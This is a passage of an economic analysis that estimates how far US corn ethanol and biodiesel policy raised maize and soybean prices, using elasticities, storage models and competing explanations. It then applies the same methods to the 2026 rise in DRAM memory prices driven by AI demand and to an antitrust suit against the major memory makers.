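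The short-run studies also used different assumptions about how easily fuel companies could adjust. The economist Bruce Babcock found effects of 10 to 15 percent per billion gallons. Tyner and colleagues, who assumed easier adjustment, found about 4 percent. In two of their scenarios, a small waiver had no effect because companies kept using the same amount of ethanol.

Hochman and Zilberman (2016), in *Corn Ethanol and US Biofuel Policy Ten Years Later*, reviewed an overlapping set of studies. The average estimate was that ethanol raised the price of maize by 24.5 percent, or 61 cents a bushel, and the highest was $3.29. This average mixes studies of large and small amounts of ethanol, so it can't be used as a multiplier for other policies. They also recorded the elasticities each study assumed. Their regression linked less responsive supply or demand to larger price effects, as the formula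 predicts, but it used only 25 estimates, and the link with demand was much weaker when they estimated it another way. They also found smaller effects in studies that included the oil market, where producers can respond to competition from ethanol. In the published version (2018), they called the effects on food and fuel prices "significant yet moderate".

### How the EPA uses the multipliers

The Environmental Protection Agency now relies on this research when it sets fuel volumes. Its draft analysis for 2026 and 2027, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025), used an estimate from Condon and colleagues that each additional billion gallons of corn ethanol raises the price of maize by 3 percent. The agency estimated that Americans would use 0.212 billion gallons more corn ethanol in 2026 with the law than without it. At that rate, the law would raise the price of maize by about 0.6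 percent, which the agency rounded to 3 cents on a bushel costing $3.97. It added that the effect could be close to zero if distilleries exported less.

The result is small mainly because the agency attributed only 0.212 billion gallons of ethanol to the law. It expected Americans to use about 14 billion gallons in 2026, but thought companies would sell nearly all of that without the law. Applying the same multiplier to the removal of all 14 billion gallons would give a price effect of 42 percent. This figure is only a rough guide, because most of the studies behind the multiplier were of much smaller changes in ethanol use.

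EPA chose a long-run multiplier because a fuel policy, unlike a drought, gives farmers time to plant more. But farmers had little time in this case, because EPA announced the final volumes on March 27, 2026, when the first year they covered was nearly a quarter over (*Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027*, 2026). With the short-run multipliers, the effect on maize would be 6 or 7 cents instead of 3, which is still small.

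The choice of multiplier matters much more for soybean oil, the raw material for much American biodiesel. The draft assumed that each additional billion gallons raises the price by 35.7 percent, about twelve times the effect for maize. The agency based this multiplier on a model by the economist Jayson Lusk, who had studied an increase of about 243 million gallons. It then applied the multiplier to the 2.4 billion gallons it attributed to its proposal for 2026, ten times the increase Lusk had studied. This gave a price increase of about 87 percent, or 33 cents on a pound of oil costing 39 cents.

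For a change this large, the result depends on how one extends the multiplier. The agency multiplied 35.7 percent by 2.4, which gives about 86 percent. If each additional billion gallons instead raised the then-current price by 35.7 percent, the total increase would be about 110 percent. The increase would be smaller if high prices brought in more canola oil or used cooking oil than Lusk's model allowed for. The direction of the effect is clear enough, but the 33-cent estimate could easily be off by 10 cents or more.

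Crushing soybeans for oil also yields meal, a by-product that farmers feed to animals. When demand for the oil rises, mills crush more beans and have more meal to sell. The agency estimated that its proposal would make meal about 19 percent cheaper, or $63 less per ton, in 2026. The same policy can therefore make cooking oil more expensive and chickens cheaper to raise. An estimate for "soybeans" or "food" would hide both effects by averaging them.

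### Using the formula for chips, power and land

The formula can be used in any market, but the demand shift and the elasticities must refer to the same one. The same ethanol takes 5 percent of the world's staple calories and a third of the American maize crop. Dividing 33 percent by 0.16 would give a price effect of over 200 percent, but that result is meaningless because 0.11 and −0.05 are elasticities of global supply and demand. American maize needs its own elasticities, which are larger because foreign buyers can turn to other suppliers. This problem is acute for electricity, since a data center may use a tiny share of the country's power but a large share of what its regional grid can deliver. For memory, the size of the shift depends on whether it is measured in chips or in silicon, because the kind used beside AI processors takes more silicon per unit.

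The elasticities also have to match the period. Suppose a new buyer wants 10 percent of a market. In the first year sellers can't build new factories, and the elasticities are 0.05 for supply and −0.15 for demand, so the price rises by 50 percent. Five years later sellers have new factories and buyers have redesigned their products. If the elasticities are now 0.6 and −0.4, the new buyer's effect on the price is 10 percent. Both figures can be correct, so an estimate is ambiguous unless it states the period it covers.

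The hardest part is finding something that, like the weather in crop studies, shifts only supply or only demand. Heat waves and cold snaps shift demand for electricity but leave what a power plant can produce at a given price roughly unchanged, so they can help to estimate supply. For memory, a fire or a power cut at a factory reduces supply for reasons unrelated to what buyers want. Such accidents are rare, and most happened when other factories had spare capacity. With every production line already full, the supply elasticity may be far lower than it was then, and the effect on prices far larger. Land has no obvious equivalent, because the features that attract a data center to a site, such as a strong grid connection, also make the site more valuable to other buyers.

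## Estimates that allow for storage and expectations

Elasticities help to estimate how far a new buyer will move a price, but not when. Baffes and Haniotis had doubted that ethanol caused the price spike, partly because maize prices hardly rose while ethanol was first expanding, then jumped as ethanol's growth slowed. But maize keeps well, so people who expect it to become scarce can store it instead of selling it now. Its price therefore depends on expected demand as well as current demand.

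### Why a price can rise before the demand arrives

Grain has a spot price, for immediate delivery, and a futures price, for delivery on a later date. A merchant can earn the difference between them by buying grain now and storing it until that date.

Suppose maize costs $2.00 a bushel, and traders learn that new distilleries will open next year. They expect the price to be $4.00 by then. Storing a bushel for a year costs 30 cents, including interest, so a merchant who buys now can expect to make $1.70. Merchants' purchases raise today's price, and the grain they will sell next year lowers the expected price. They keep buying until the gap is down to 30 cents, perhaps with maize at $2.90 today and $3.20 next year. Today's price has then risen 45 percent, a year before the distilleries open.

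Inventory demand is the amount of grain that people want to carry into the next year at a given expected price. Merchants can raise it, and so can farmers who delay selling their crops. A computer maker that orders memory chips long before it needs them has the same effect in the chip market.

Storage can move grain only from the present to the future. After a drought, nobody can borrow from next year's harvest, so the spot price may be well above the futures price. Even then some grain stays in storage, because a mill that runs out has to stop work. Economists call this benefit of having grain at hand the convenience yield.

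Different events therefore affect stocks and the two prices differently:

| Event | Stocks | Spot price | Futures price for the next harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor harvest this year | Fall | Rises a lot | Rises a little |
| News of extra demand next year | Rise | Rises | Rises more |
| Lasting extra demand that starts now, as a surprise | Fall | Rises a lot | Rises about as much |

In 2006, traders had good reason to expect demand for maize to grow. *Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies* (Carter, Rausser and Smith, 2017) reports that American distilleries could make 4.3 billion gallons of ethanol a year at the start of 2006, and that companies were building capacity for another 1.8 billion. By the start of 2007, they were building capacity for 5.6 billion, more than the industry had produced in 2006. The Department of Agriculture's projections of ethanol use almost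 doubled between February 2006 and February 2007.

Prices moved as the second row of the table suggests. Maize rose by about 50 percent in the autumn of 2006. In *Commodity Price Adjustment in a Competitive Storage Model*, Roberts and Tran (2012) found that futures prices for maize, soybeans and wheat rose much further above spot prices that year. They added that the Australian drought and demand from Asia could also have made traders expect higher prices, so the wider gap alone doesn't show that ethanol caused it.

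### Separating lasting demand from passing shortages

Carter and colleagues used these patterns to estimate how much the 2007 expansion of the Renewable Fuel Standard raised the price of maize. Their model is a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each of several variables from the past values of all of them. The parts it fails to predict are called shocks. The model is "structural" because the economists add assumptions that let them interpret the shocks as particular causes, such as a bad harvest or a change in inventory demand.

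The model has four variables, each measured once a year:

- an index of world economic activity, based on what it costs to ship dry cargo such as coal and iron ore
- American maize stocks at the end of August, just before the new harvest
- the futures price in March for delivery in December, after the next harvest
- the convenience yield, calculated from the gap between spot and futures prices after allowing for interest and warehouse charges.

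The model includes the index because a booming world economy raises the price of most commodities. Maize made up less than 2 percent of the dry cargo shipped by sea in the 2000s, so the maize market can hardly have affected the index. The other three variables separate lasting shocks from passing ones. Merchants can soften the effect of one bad harvest by selling from their stocks. They can't do this for long if demand has risen permanently, so a lasting increase raises the price more than a temporary one of the same size.

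It was hard to estimate how much more grain becomes available for storage when the price rises by 1 percent. Most changes in stocks come from good and bad harvests, and the data contain few independent changes in inventory demand from which to measure this response. Carter and colleagues therefore set limits on it instead of choosing a single value, which is why they call their model "partially identified".

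The lower limit is 0.25. They assumed that a 1 percent price rise cuts maize use by at least 0.1 percent. Stocks had never exceeded 40 percent of a year's use, so the maize saved would add at least 0.25 percent to stocks (0.1 / 0.4). For the upper limit, they assumed that farmers and buyers can respond at least as strongly next year as this year, which gave 3.3. Across this very wide range, the estimated effect on spot prices varied only from 28 to 32 percent. The estimated effect on stocks was much less certain, from 10 to 34 percent.

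### The 30 percent estimate

Carter and colleagues fitted the model to data from 1961 to 2005 and used it to simulate prices from 2006 onward. They included the actual changes in world economic activity and storage costs, and the difference between each American harvest and the government's May forecast. They left out every other shock to the supply of stocks or to inventory demand, and treated the gap between actual and simulated prices as the effect of the ethanol boom.

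On average, they found that maize was about 30 percent more expensive in the crop years from 2006 to 2014. More exactly, the estimate is 31 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 13 to 54 percent. These are differences in logarithms, which they call percentages. For small changes the two are nearly equal, but a difference of 0.31 in logarithms means that the price was 36 percent higher, and the interval becomes 14 to 72 percent. Converted in this way, the effect varied a lot between years:

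| Crop year | Price effect |
|---|---|
| 2006/07 | 31% |
| 2007/08 | 51% |
| 2008/09 | 9% |
| 2009/10 | 12% |
| 2010/11 | 70% |
| 2011/12 | 75% |
| 2012/13 | 38% |
| 2013/14 | 23% |
| 2014/15 | 34% |

The effect was already large in the first year, when many of the distilleries were still under construction. It shrank after the financial crisis, when oil prices and demand for gasoline fell, and was largest in two years of disappointing harvests.

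They also estimated the long-run effect directly, by permanently adding to demand the net 1.3 billion bushels of maize that the enlarged law's extra 5.5 billion gallons require each year. This raised the price in the model by 31 percent, again in logarithms, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 95 percent. The interval is wide partly because 1.3 billion bushels is about as much as the country normally had in storage, so the model has to predict prices far outside ordinary experience.

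Dividing 31 percent by 5.5 billion gallons gives about 5.6 percent per billion gallons. This is higher than the average of 2 to 3 percent that Condon and colleagues reported in 2013, or the 3 to 4 percent in their final version. It is near the lower end of the short-run estimates, which mostly ran from 4 to 15 percent. The figure may be higher than the averages because the model was estimated from year-to-year changes, which give farmers little time to adjust. But the confidence interval runs from 1 to 17 percent per billion gallons, so the data are compatible with almost all of the other studies.

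Smith later extended the method to other crops in *Effects of the Renewable Fuel Standard on Corn, Soybean and Wheat Prices*, which the National Wildlife Federation funded. For 2006 to 2010, he found the same price effects that Lark and colleagues later reported, including 31 percent for maize. This is an ordinary percentage, and it matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. The 80 percent intervals were 14 to 58 percent for maize and 2 to 55 percent for soybeans.

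### How much of the effect belongs to ethanol

The simulation from 2006 onward is partly a residual attribution, like Mitchell's. It allows for world growth and American harvests much more carefully than his does, but it still attributes the remaining shocks to ethanol. Smith acknowledged that this attribution becomes less credible over time. For example, his simulation did not include a severe drought in Argentina and Brazil that raised soybean prices in the 2011 crop year. He therefore based his main estimates on the first five years.

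As a check, Carter and colleagues applied their method to 1999–2005, before the boom. They found that maize was 8 percent more expensive than in the simulation, with an interval that included zero. This effect is reassuringly much smaller than 31 percent, but it suggests that the method can be off by several percentage points. Ethanol production was also growing in those years, so part of the 8 percent may be real.

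Berry and colleagues raised a more technical objection. The model treats past prices as given when identifying new shocks. If traders can see a pest outbreak coming, past prices already reflect it, and the model's estimate of how the market responds may be wrong. The long-run estimate starts from a known quantity of maize, so it avoids the problem of unexplained shocks after 2005, but this objection still applies to it.

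Even if the estimated price effect is right, the law may not have caused all of it. In the counterfactual, ethanol production rises from 3.9 billion gallons in 2005 to 8.8 billion in 2014, continuing the 2002 to 2005 trend. Carter and colleagues compared this path with Bruce Babcock's model of how much ethanol companies would have used without government help. If drivers value ethanol only for its energy, the model gives 7.7 to 9.3 billion gallons a year. If they pay as much for a gallon of ethanol as for a gallon of gasoline, it gives about 13 billion, close to actual use in 2014, which would mean the law had almost no effect.

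Carter and colleagues preferred the lower figures. They noted that from May 2007 to October 2014 ethanol cost 79 percent as much as gasoline after the tax credit, which is closer to its energy value of 65 percent than to 100 percent. They also argued that companies might not have built so many distilleries without a guaranteed market. Both arguments are reasonable, but the choice matters as much as anything in the price model.

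### Overshooting

Roberts and Tran used a theoretical model to simulate a world market for maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. In the model, merchants store grain whenever they expect to profit from it, and farmers plant according to the price they expect. American ethanol gradually adds 5.4 percent to demand between 2005 and 2015. They solved the model by starting with the market after 2015 and working backward year by year, so that merchants in each year take later demand into account.

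In their main version, supply and demand respond very little to price, with elasticities of 0.01 and −0.06. The price of enough grain to feed one person for a year rises from $30 to $54 in the long run, an increase of nearly 80 percent. The path to that price depends on when the market learns of the new demand. If traders know about it in 2006, the price rises to about $39 in the first year and then climbs gradually. If all of the new demand arrives at once, unexpectedly, the price jumps to about $86 and later falls back.

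The overshoot happens because farmers can't plant more until the next season, so only existing stocks can make up the difference. The price rises by an average of $101 if supplies are in the lowest tenth of their usual range when the surprise comes, and by $26 if they are in the highest tenth. An estimate from a year when supplies were low is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of the same demand in a year when they are high.

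They then fed actual harvests from 2006 to 2011 into the model. Depending on the elasticities, ethanol accounted for 11 to 30 percent of the rise in food prices between 2005 and 2011. In the 30 percent version, the initial jump in 2006 equaled 54 percent of the full six-year rise, so the effect later shrank by almost half.

That jump was also larger than the actual price increase in 2006, which is a reason to doubt that version. In the main model, merchants also ran out of grain in nearly a tenth of the simulated years, although world stocks have never run out. Because the model stores too little grain, it probably exaggerates sudden price spikes. When Roberts and Tran used elasticities close to those of Roberts and Schlenker, ethanol's share was only 11 to 14 percent. Overshooting is plausible in general, but its size in 2006 is much less certain.

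### Why the three estimates differ

Hausman, Auffhammer and Berck (2012), in *Farm Acreage Shocks and Crop Prices*, also used a structural vector autoregression, but studied how prices respond when farmers take land out of food production. They found that ethanol growth in 2006/07 explained about 27 percent of that year's rise in maize prices. Carter and colleagues restated this effect as 24 cents a bushel, or less than 10 percent of the price. The 27 percent is larger because it is a share of the price rise, which was about 89 cents.

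| Estimate | Demand removed | Price studied | Reported result | Price effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | Ethanol above its earlier trend | US maize, 2006–2014 | 31% (logarithms) | 36% |
| Hausman and colleagues | Growth of ethanol in 2006/07 | US maize, 2007 | 27% of the rise | Under 10% |
| Roberts and Tran | Growth of US ethanol since 2005 | Four staple crops worldwide, 2011 | 11–30% of the rise | 11–30%, if prices doubled |

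The last entry is only a rough conversion. Roberts and Tran began with the 2005 price and added the effects of ethanol and actual harvests, but no other causes. If the price doubled from 100 to 200 and ethanol caused 30 percent of the increase, ethanol raised the price by 30 points, or 30 percent of the starting price.

The estimates differ most for 2006/07, for which Carter and colleagues found an effect of 31 percent and Hausman and colleagues one of less than 10 percent. The main reason is probably that Hausman and colleagues counted only the additional ethanol made that year, while Carter and colleagues also counted the maize that people held back for later years because they expected ethanol production to grow.

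### Oil prices as the cause

Some economists blamed expensive oil, which raises both farmers' costs and the demand for ethanol, for most of the increase in food prices. Biofuels Digest's *World Bank economists conclude food price increases sparked largely by oil price* reported an analysis that compared 1997–2004 with 2005–2012. The analysis attributed more than half of the price increases for maize, wheat, rice, soybeans and palm oil to crude oil, followed by low stocks and exchange rates.

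Oil and maize prices did move together for a while. In *Commodity Price Volatility in the Biofuel Era*, Hertel and Beckman (2012) calculated a correlation of 0.32 between monthly prices from January 2001 to August 2007, when oil was below $75 a barrel. The correlation was 0.92 over the next 14 months, when oil was above $75, and then fell to 0.56. They attributed this to changes in what determined ethanol production. When oil was expensive, companies wanted more ethanol than the law required, so the oil price affected how much they would pay for maize. When oil became cheap, the mandate and the 10 percent blending limit mattered more.

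This explanation makes sense, but two prices that both rise and then fall will be highly correlated over 14 months even if they are unrelated. Baumeister and Kilian (2014), in *Do oil price increases cause higher food prices?*, compared monthly percentage changes, which largely avoids the problem. The correlation between oil and maize was −0.09 before May 2006 and 0.17 afterward. The two prices moved in the same direction in 51 percent of months before May 2006 and 60 percent afterward, compared with 50 percent for two unrelated prices.

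One test of whether oil prices themselves affect crop prices uses Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, when oil prices jumped for reasons unrelated to the world economy or to farming. Farmers paid more for fuel, but the prices of fertilizer, animal feed, maize, wheat and soybeans did not noticeably respond. This is good evidence that higher farming costs did not quickly raise crop prices at that time. It doesn't rule out a link after 2006, when far more maize went into fuel.

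The rise in oil prices from 2003 to 2008 was different because it came largely from fast growth in Asia. That growth also gave people there more money to spend on meat and dairy products, which increased demand for animal feed. Baumeister and Kilian concluded that the growth had raised both oil and food prices and accounted for most of the connection between them. A study that attributes the whole connection to oil will therefore overstate oil's effect.

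Oil prices also probably rose too little to be the main cause of the rise in maize prices. Adjusted for inflation, the price of oil rose 35 percent between May 2006 and May 2013, while the price American farmers received for maize rose 182 percent. Hertel and Beckman cite an estimate that a 1 percent rise in the oil price raises the maize price by 0.31 percent without a biofuel mandate and by 0.17 percent with one. Even at the higher rate, oil would have made maize only about 10 percent more expensive over those seven years. The comparison is rough, partly because the 2012 drought was still keeping maize expensive in 2013.

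Oil and ethanol also overlap as explanations. Hertel and Beckman report an earlier estimate that higher oil prices caused about two thirds of the growth in American ethanol from 2001 to 2006, and that the switch from MTBE caused the rest. If expensive oil leads companies to make ethanol, and ethanol makes maize expensive, then removing either cause would have made maize cheaper. An analysis that lists oil and low stocks as causes may be counting biofuels under both, since ethanol production also helped to reduce maize stocks.

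### Financial speculation

Some people blamed the price spike on investment funds that had moved into commodities. A fund that buys maize futures usually doesn't take delivery of the maize, so its purchases don't directly reduce the supply for food and feed. They can raise the spot price if they push up the futures price and merchants respond by storing more grain. This kind of speculation should therefore increase stocks.

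Falling stocks are evidence against the idea that speculators were causing people to hoard. By Mitchell's figures, world wheat stocks fell by almost half between 2001 and 2007. Rising stocks are harder to interpret, because merchants who correctly expect an ethanol boom also store more. Carter and colleagues estimated that American maize stocks were about twice as large, on average, as they would have been without the increases in inventory demand after 2006. They assumed that ethanol caused these increases, so if investment funds caused some of them, their estimate of ethanol's effect is too high.

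Baumeister and Kilian dismissed speculation as an explanation because studies of the oil market had found no support for it, which they thought made it implausible for other commodities. This is only indirect evidence about food, but it puts the burden on those who blame the funds to show how futures purchases reduced the amount of grain for sale.

### What a predictive test can show

Many studies of these questions use a test named after the economist Clive Granger. A researcher first predicts a price from its own past values, then adds the past values of another series, such as the price of oil. If this improves the prediction, researchers say that the oil price "Granger-causes" the first price. The test can show that one series helps forecast another, but not that one causes the other, because both may respond to a third event at different speeds.

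The test can even reverse cause and effect for storable goods. Maize prices jumped in the autumn of 2006 as traders saw distilleries being built and anticipated their demand, but ethanol production grew most in 2007 and 2008. A researcher who ran the test on these years might find that maize prices help to predict ethanol production but not the reverse, and wrongly conclude that companies made more ethanol because maize had become expensive.

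The test can also miss a real effect. Suppose oil becomes more expensive on Monday, and traders bid up maize futures the same day because they expect ethanol companies to buy more maize. By Tuesday, Monday's oil price no longer helps predict the price of maize, which already reflects it. Hertel and Beckman describe a study by Ubilava and Holt in which energy prices did not improve forecasts of maize futures between October 2006 and June 2009. They thought this appeared to conflict with other work that found a stable long-run relationship among oil, ethanol and maize prices. But both findings can be true if traders respond quickly.

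Timing alone can't show whether a source of demand raised a price. Prices may rise before the new buyers arrive because people are preparing for them, and a rise that coincides with their arrival may have another cause. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about quantities, stocks and expectations.

It is just as hard to tell from the price when an effect has ended. Farmers can plant more after a few seasons, so a sudden increase in demand may raise the price a lot at first and less later. But better harvests also made maize cheaper after 2012, and Smith found that its price would have fallen even without the enlarged fuel law. Carter and colleagues estimated that the ethanol boom was still making maize about a third more expensive in the 2014/15 crop year, when prices were well below their peak.

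## Memory chips: applying the methods to DRAM

Economists who studied maize had decades of harvest records and an active futures market. The data on memory chips (DRAM) are much more limited, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of the price rise AI caused. The closest work is probably *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), but it is a scenario analysis of how scarce memory might affect the AI industry. Wafer counts, price forecasts and a few dated events still give some idea of which explanations are plausible.

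### How AI demand reaches ordinary memory

Memory chips are made on thin silicon discs called wafers. Manufacturers can use the same wafer capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI processors, DDR5 for servers and PCs, or low-power memory for phones, so making more of one means making less of the others until they build new factories. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimated that HBM took 18 percent of the three largest manufacturers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, and would take 22 percent at the end of 2026 and 30 percent a year later. In September, a Samsung executive gave similar figures of about 20 percent at the time and almost 30 percent in 2027 (卜, 2026, *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*).

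HBM uses more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM. By TrendForce's figures, the 22 percent of wafers used for HBM yields only 9 percent of the bits, so a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds about 2.9 times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. Micron put the ratio at three and said it was growing with every generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). Taiwan's Commercial Times, as summarized in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), used a ratio of four.

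Ethanol plants return about 30 percent of their maize to the market as animal feed, but HBM production has no by-product that offsets its use of wafers. Each gigabyte of HBM takes the place of about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. If manufacturers had used all their HBM wafers for ordinary DRAM at the end of 2026, they could have made about 28 percent more ordinary DRAM. HBM's small share of bits shipped therefore understates its effect on supply.

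Analysts can also count the extra silicon twice, because HBM's share of wafers already includes it. 卜 made this mistake in writing that when HBM goes from 20 to 30 percent of wafers, the squeeze on ordinary memory may be two to three times that change, because HBM uses three times the area. In that example, ordinary memory goes from 80 to 70 percent of wafers, so its output falls by an eighth if total capacity stays the same, and by less if capacity grows.

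HBM alone doesn't explain the price rise in 2026, because its share of all bits rose by only one percentage point that year and total shipments grew. Counterpoint put third-quarter shipments 4 percent above a year earlier, and a forecast by Pant (2026) for the research firm Gartner, in *Forecast*, implies growth of about 12 percent for the full year. Output of ordinary memory therefore probably rose between 3 and 10 percent. But servers took more of it, and Pant expected phones and PCs to get 7 percent fewer gigabytes than they otherwise would have.

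AI is also responsible for part of that server demand. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) described a shift from one general-purpose processor per four AI processors toward one per AI processor, because AI agents need a lot of ordinary computing. The general-purpose processors use DDR5. TrendForce found that by the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of server DDR5 earned more revenue than a wafer of HBM. *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, July 2026) reported that both companies were moving their flexible capacity to server DDR5 and other conventional memory.

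This reversal happened quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. But manufacturers set HBM prices once a year, so those prices couldn't rise with the market. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reported that in January 2026 analysts expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 54 to 116 percent that year, depending on the manufacturer, and HBM prices only 1 to 22 percent. An economist who compared only these price changes might wrongly conclude that AI had little to do with the shortage.

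AI's share of the market is hard to measure for the same reason. HBM alone takes about 22 percent of wafers. Pant expected servers to use 38 percent of all bits in 2026. If that includes HBM, servers take about 47 percent of wafers by TrendForce's ratios, but many of those servers run websites and payrolls rather than AI. AI's share of wafers is therefore probably between 22 and 47 percent, depending on which servers one counts as AI.

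### A price effect from the elasticity formula

The elasticity formula used for maize can also be used to estimate an elasticity from a shortfall and a price increase. Pant expected a shortfall of 6.3 percent to raise the average DRAM price by 125 percent in 2026, which implies a combined elasticity (supply plus demand, ignoring the minus sign) of 6.3 / 125, or about 0.05. Logarithms are better for changes this large, and they give about 0.08. Both values are lower than the 0.16 that Berry and colleagues found for the world's staple crops.

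This figure is rough because it depends on what the forecaster means by a shortfall. The calculation is right if 6.3 percent is the gap that would have existed at the old price. If it is what buyers still lack after the price has risen and some have given up, the demand shift was bigger and so is the elasticity. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) put the 2026 shortfall at only 1 to 2 percent, which would imply a combined elasticity of 0.01 to 0.02 for the same price rise.

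An earlier shortage gives a higher value. Evertiq reported in 2018 that DRAM prices had risen 47 percent in a year. The amount of memory sold had grown by about 13 percent, while manufacturers were talking of 20 percent growth. If the shortfall was the difference between these growth rates, the combined elasticity was about 0.16, calculated using logarithms. This estimate is crude too, because what manufacturers plan to sell isn't the same as what customers want to buy.

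The next table shows the price effect for different amounts of AI demand. The last two columns assume that the elasticities stay the same at every price.

| Share of demand removed | Simple formula, 0.05 | Logarithms, 0.08 | Logarithms, 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 90% | 38% |
| 10% | 200% | 270% | 93% |
| 20% | 400% | 1,500% | 300% |
| 30% | 600% | 8,500% | 830% |

For 5 percent of demand, the simple formula and the first logarithmic version nearly agree, because both come from a forecast about a shift of similar size. For 20 percent, they differ by a factor of almost four. For 30 percent, the logarithmic version implies that memory costs 86 times what it would without AI. That is absurd, because without AI demand, manufacturers would shut down production lines and phone makers would double the memory in every phone long before prices fell that far.

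The share of the increase varies less. By Counterpoint's figures, the average price in the third quarter of 2026 was about 4.5 times that of a year earlier. Removing 20 percent of demand gives a share between 97 and 121 percent in all three versions. (A share above 100 percent means the price would have fallen without that demand.) When a price more than quadruples, any cause that multiplied it by at least four accounts for nearly all of the increase or more, whether the true multiple is four or sixteen.

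But the result still depends on which demand is removed. The 20 percent would be most or all of AI's demand, including what already existed in 2025. HBM's growth during 2026 was only about four percentage points of wafer capacity, so removing that growth alone gives a result near the first row, where the share of the increase is between 35 and 64 percent. This excludes the growth in AI companies' purchases of server memory, which nobody publishes separately.

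The elasticities are also unlikely to stay the same as prices rise. If memory makes up 5 percent of the cost of a data center, doubling its price hardly affects the decision to build. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, with total spending rising 50 percent between the two years. These forecasts imply that the companies will spend about 9 percent less on everything else in 2027, yet TrendForce also expects server shipments to grow by more than 17 percent that year. It seems more likely that buyers would cut back or that memory would be cheaper than forecast. Deloitte (2026) estimated much lower shares of data center investment, about 30 percent in 2026 and 36 percent in 2027, but even these give cloud companies good reason to care about the price.

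Long-term contracts with price caps covered nearly half of all DRAM purchases in the fourth quarter, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). If buyers with caps don't cut back, the other buyers have to make the whole adjustment, and their price must move about twice as far as it would without the caps. An average price across both groups hides this larger move. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that manufacturers were restricting shipments even as price increases slowed, so the price alone also understates how scarce memory is for buyers who can't get any.

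### Checking other causes against the dates

DRAM prices and shipments both rose in 2026, so demand must have increased. If manufacturers had only cut production, shipments would have fallen as prices rose. Other causes may still have contributed to the price increase by keeping supply from growing faster.

**Production cuts after the last glut.** Memory was so cheap in 2022 that SK Hynix and Micron announced cuts late that year, and Samsung followed in April 2023. Prices began to climb steeply only in the second half of 2025, so the cuts can't have caused the climb directly. They could have contributed if companies also invested less in new factories. Deloitte writes that building a memory factory and scaling up production often takes three to five years, so a plant that a company decided against in 2023 would have been ready in 2026 or later.

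In February 2025, the trade paper DigiTimes reported that the big three planned to stop making the older DDR3 and DDR4 memory by the end of the year, partly because competitors were dumping it at low prices (cited in *SEER*, a 2026 paper on forecasting prices). *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026) cites a forecast that by the end of 2026 DDR4 capacity would be a quarter to a third of what it was in early 2025. The timing of this withdrawal fits the first price increases well. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) called the big manufacturers' withdrawal the key cause of the shortage of the simple memory used in routers and televisions.

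The retirement of DDR4 is a weaker explanation for the rise in DDR5 prices. A production line that stops making DDR4 can make something newer, which should increase the supply of DDR5 unless the line switches to HBM. Some DDR4 buyers will have switched to DDR5, but that did not add to total demand for memory. Manufacturers also left DDR4 partly because AI customers paid more for other products, so listing the retirement as a separate cause counts some of AI's effect twice.

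Tariffs first led DRAM buyers to order early, before cloud and AI demand took over, according to a TrendForce report sold through GII Research. This fits the spring of 2025, but early orders reduce later demand, and the steepest price increases came in the first half of 2026. Contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter alone, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). American export controls on chipmaking equipment don't explain the timing either, because they began in 2022. They may have kept Chinese manufacturers from expanding faster, which would make prices more sensitive to new demand.

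The market turned in the third quarter of 2025, when cloud companies began stockpiling server DDR5 and planning purchases for 2026 and 2027, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that a year later PC makers were still buying heavily despite weak sales, because they expected even less memory to be available in 2027.

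Stockpiling can have a very large but temporary effect on prices. If every buyer decides to hold four more weeks of memory and builds up the extra stock over a year, demand rises by almost 8 percent that year. With a combined elasticity of 0.05, that alone would raise the price by about 150 percent. The effect disappears once buyers have the stock they want, and reverses if they start to use it up. Whether to attribute this effect to AI is the same choice as with the rice export bans, because companies hoarded partly because they expected AI to make memory scarce and partly because others were hoarding.

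Forecasts from the time suggest that demand was higher than expected. In June 2025, Gartner expected the average DRAM price to rise 7 percent that year, and named both AI and tariffs as reasons. Late that year, TrendForce expected server shipments to grow about 4 percent in 2026, but by July 2026 it had raised its estimate to 17 percent. The price may therefore have overshot, as in Roberts and Tran's model of grain storage. If so, the price effect measured in 2026 will be larger than the lasting one.

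### Three suppliers and an antitrust suit

Seventeen consumers and small businesses sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in California on June 25, 2026, accusing them of agreeing to restrict the supply of ordinary memory. According to the complaint, the three companies had more than 91 percent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025. On November 14, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, as LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) reported. A judge takes the allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling does not establish that the companies colluded.

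Companies in a concentrated market may lawfully copy each other, so the plaintiffs had to point to behavior that makes little sense without an agreement. Wise found that the move to HBM didn't meet this standard, because HBM was more profitable when the move began. Other allegations did:

- The three companies signed long-term contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused them to major buyers of ordinary DRAM.
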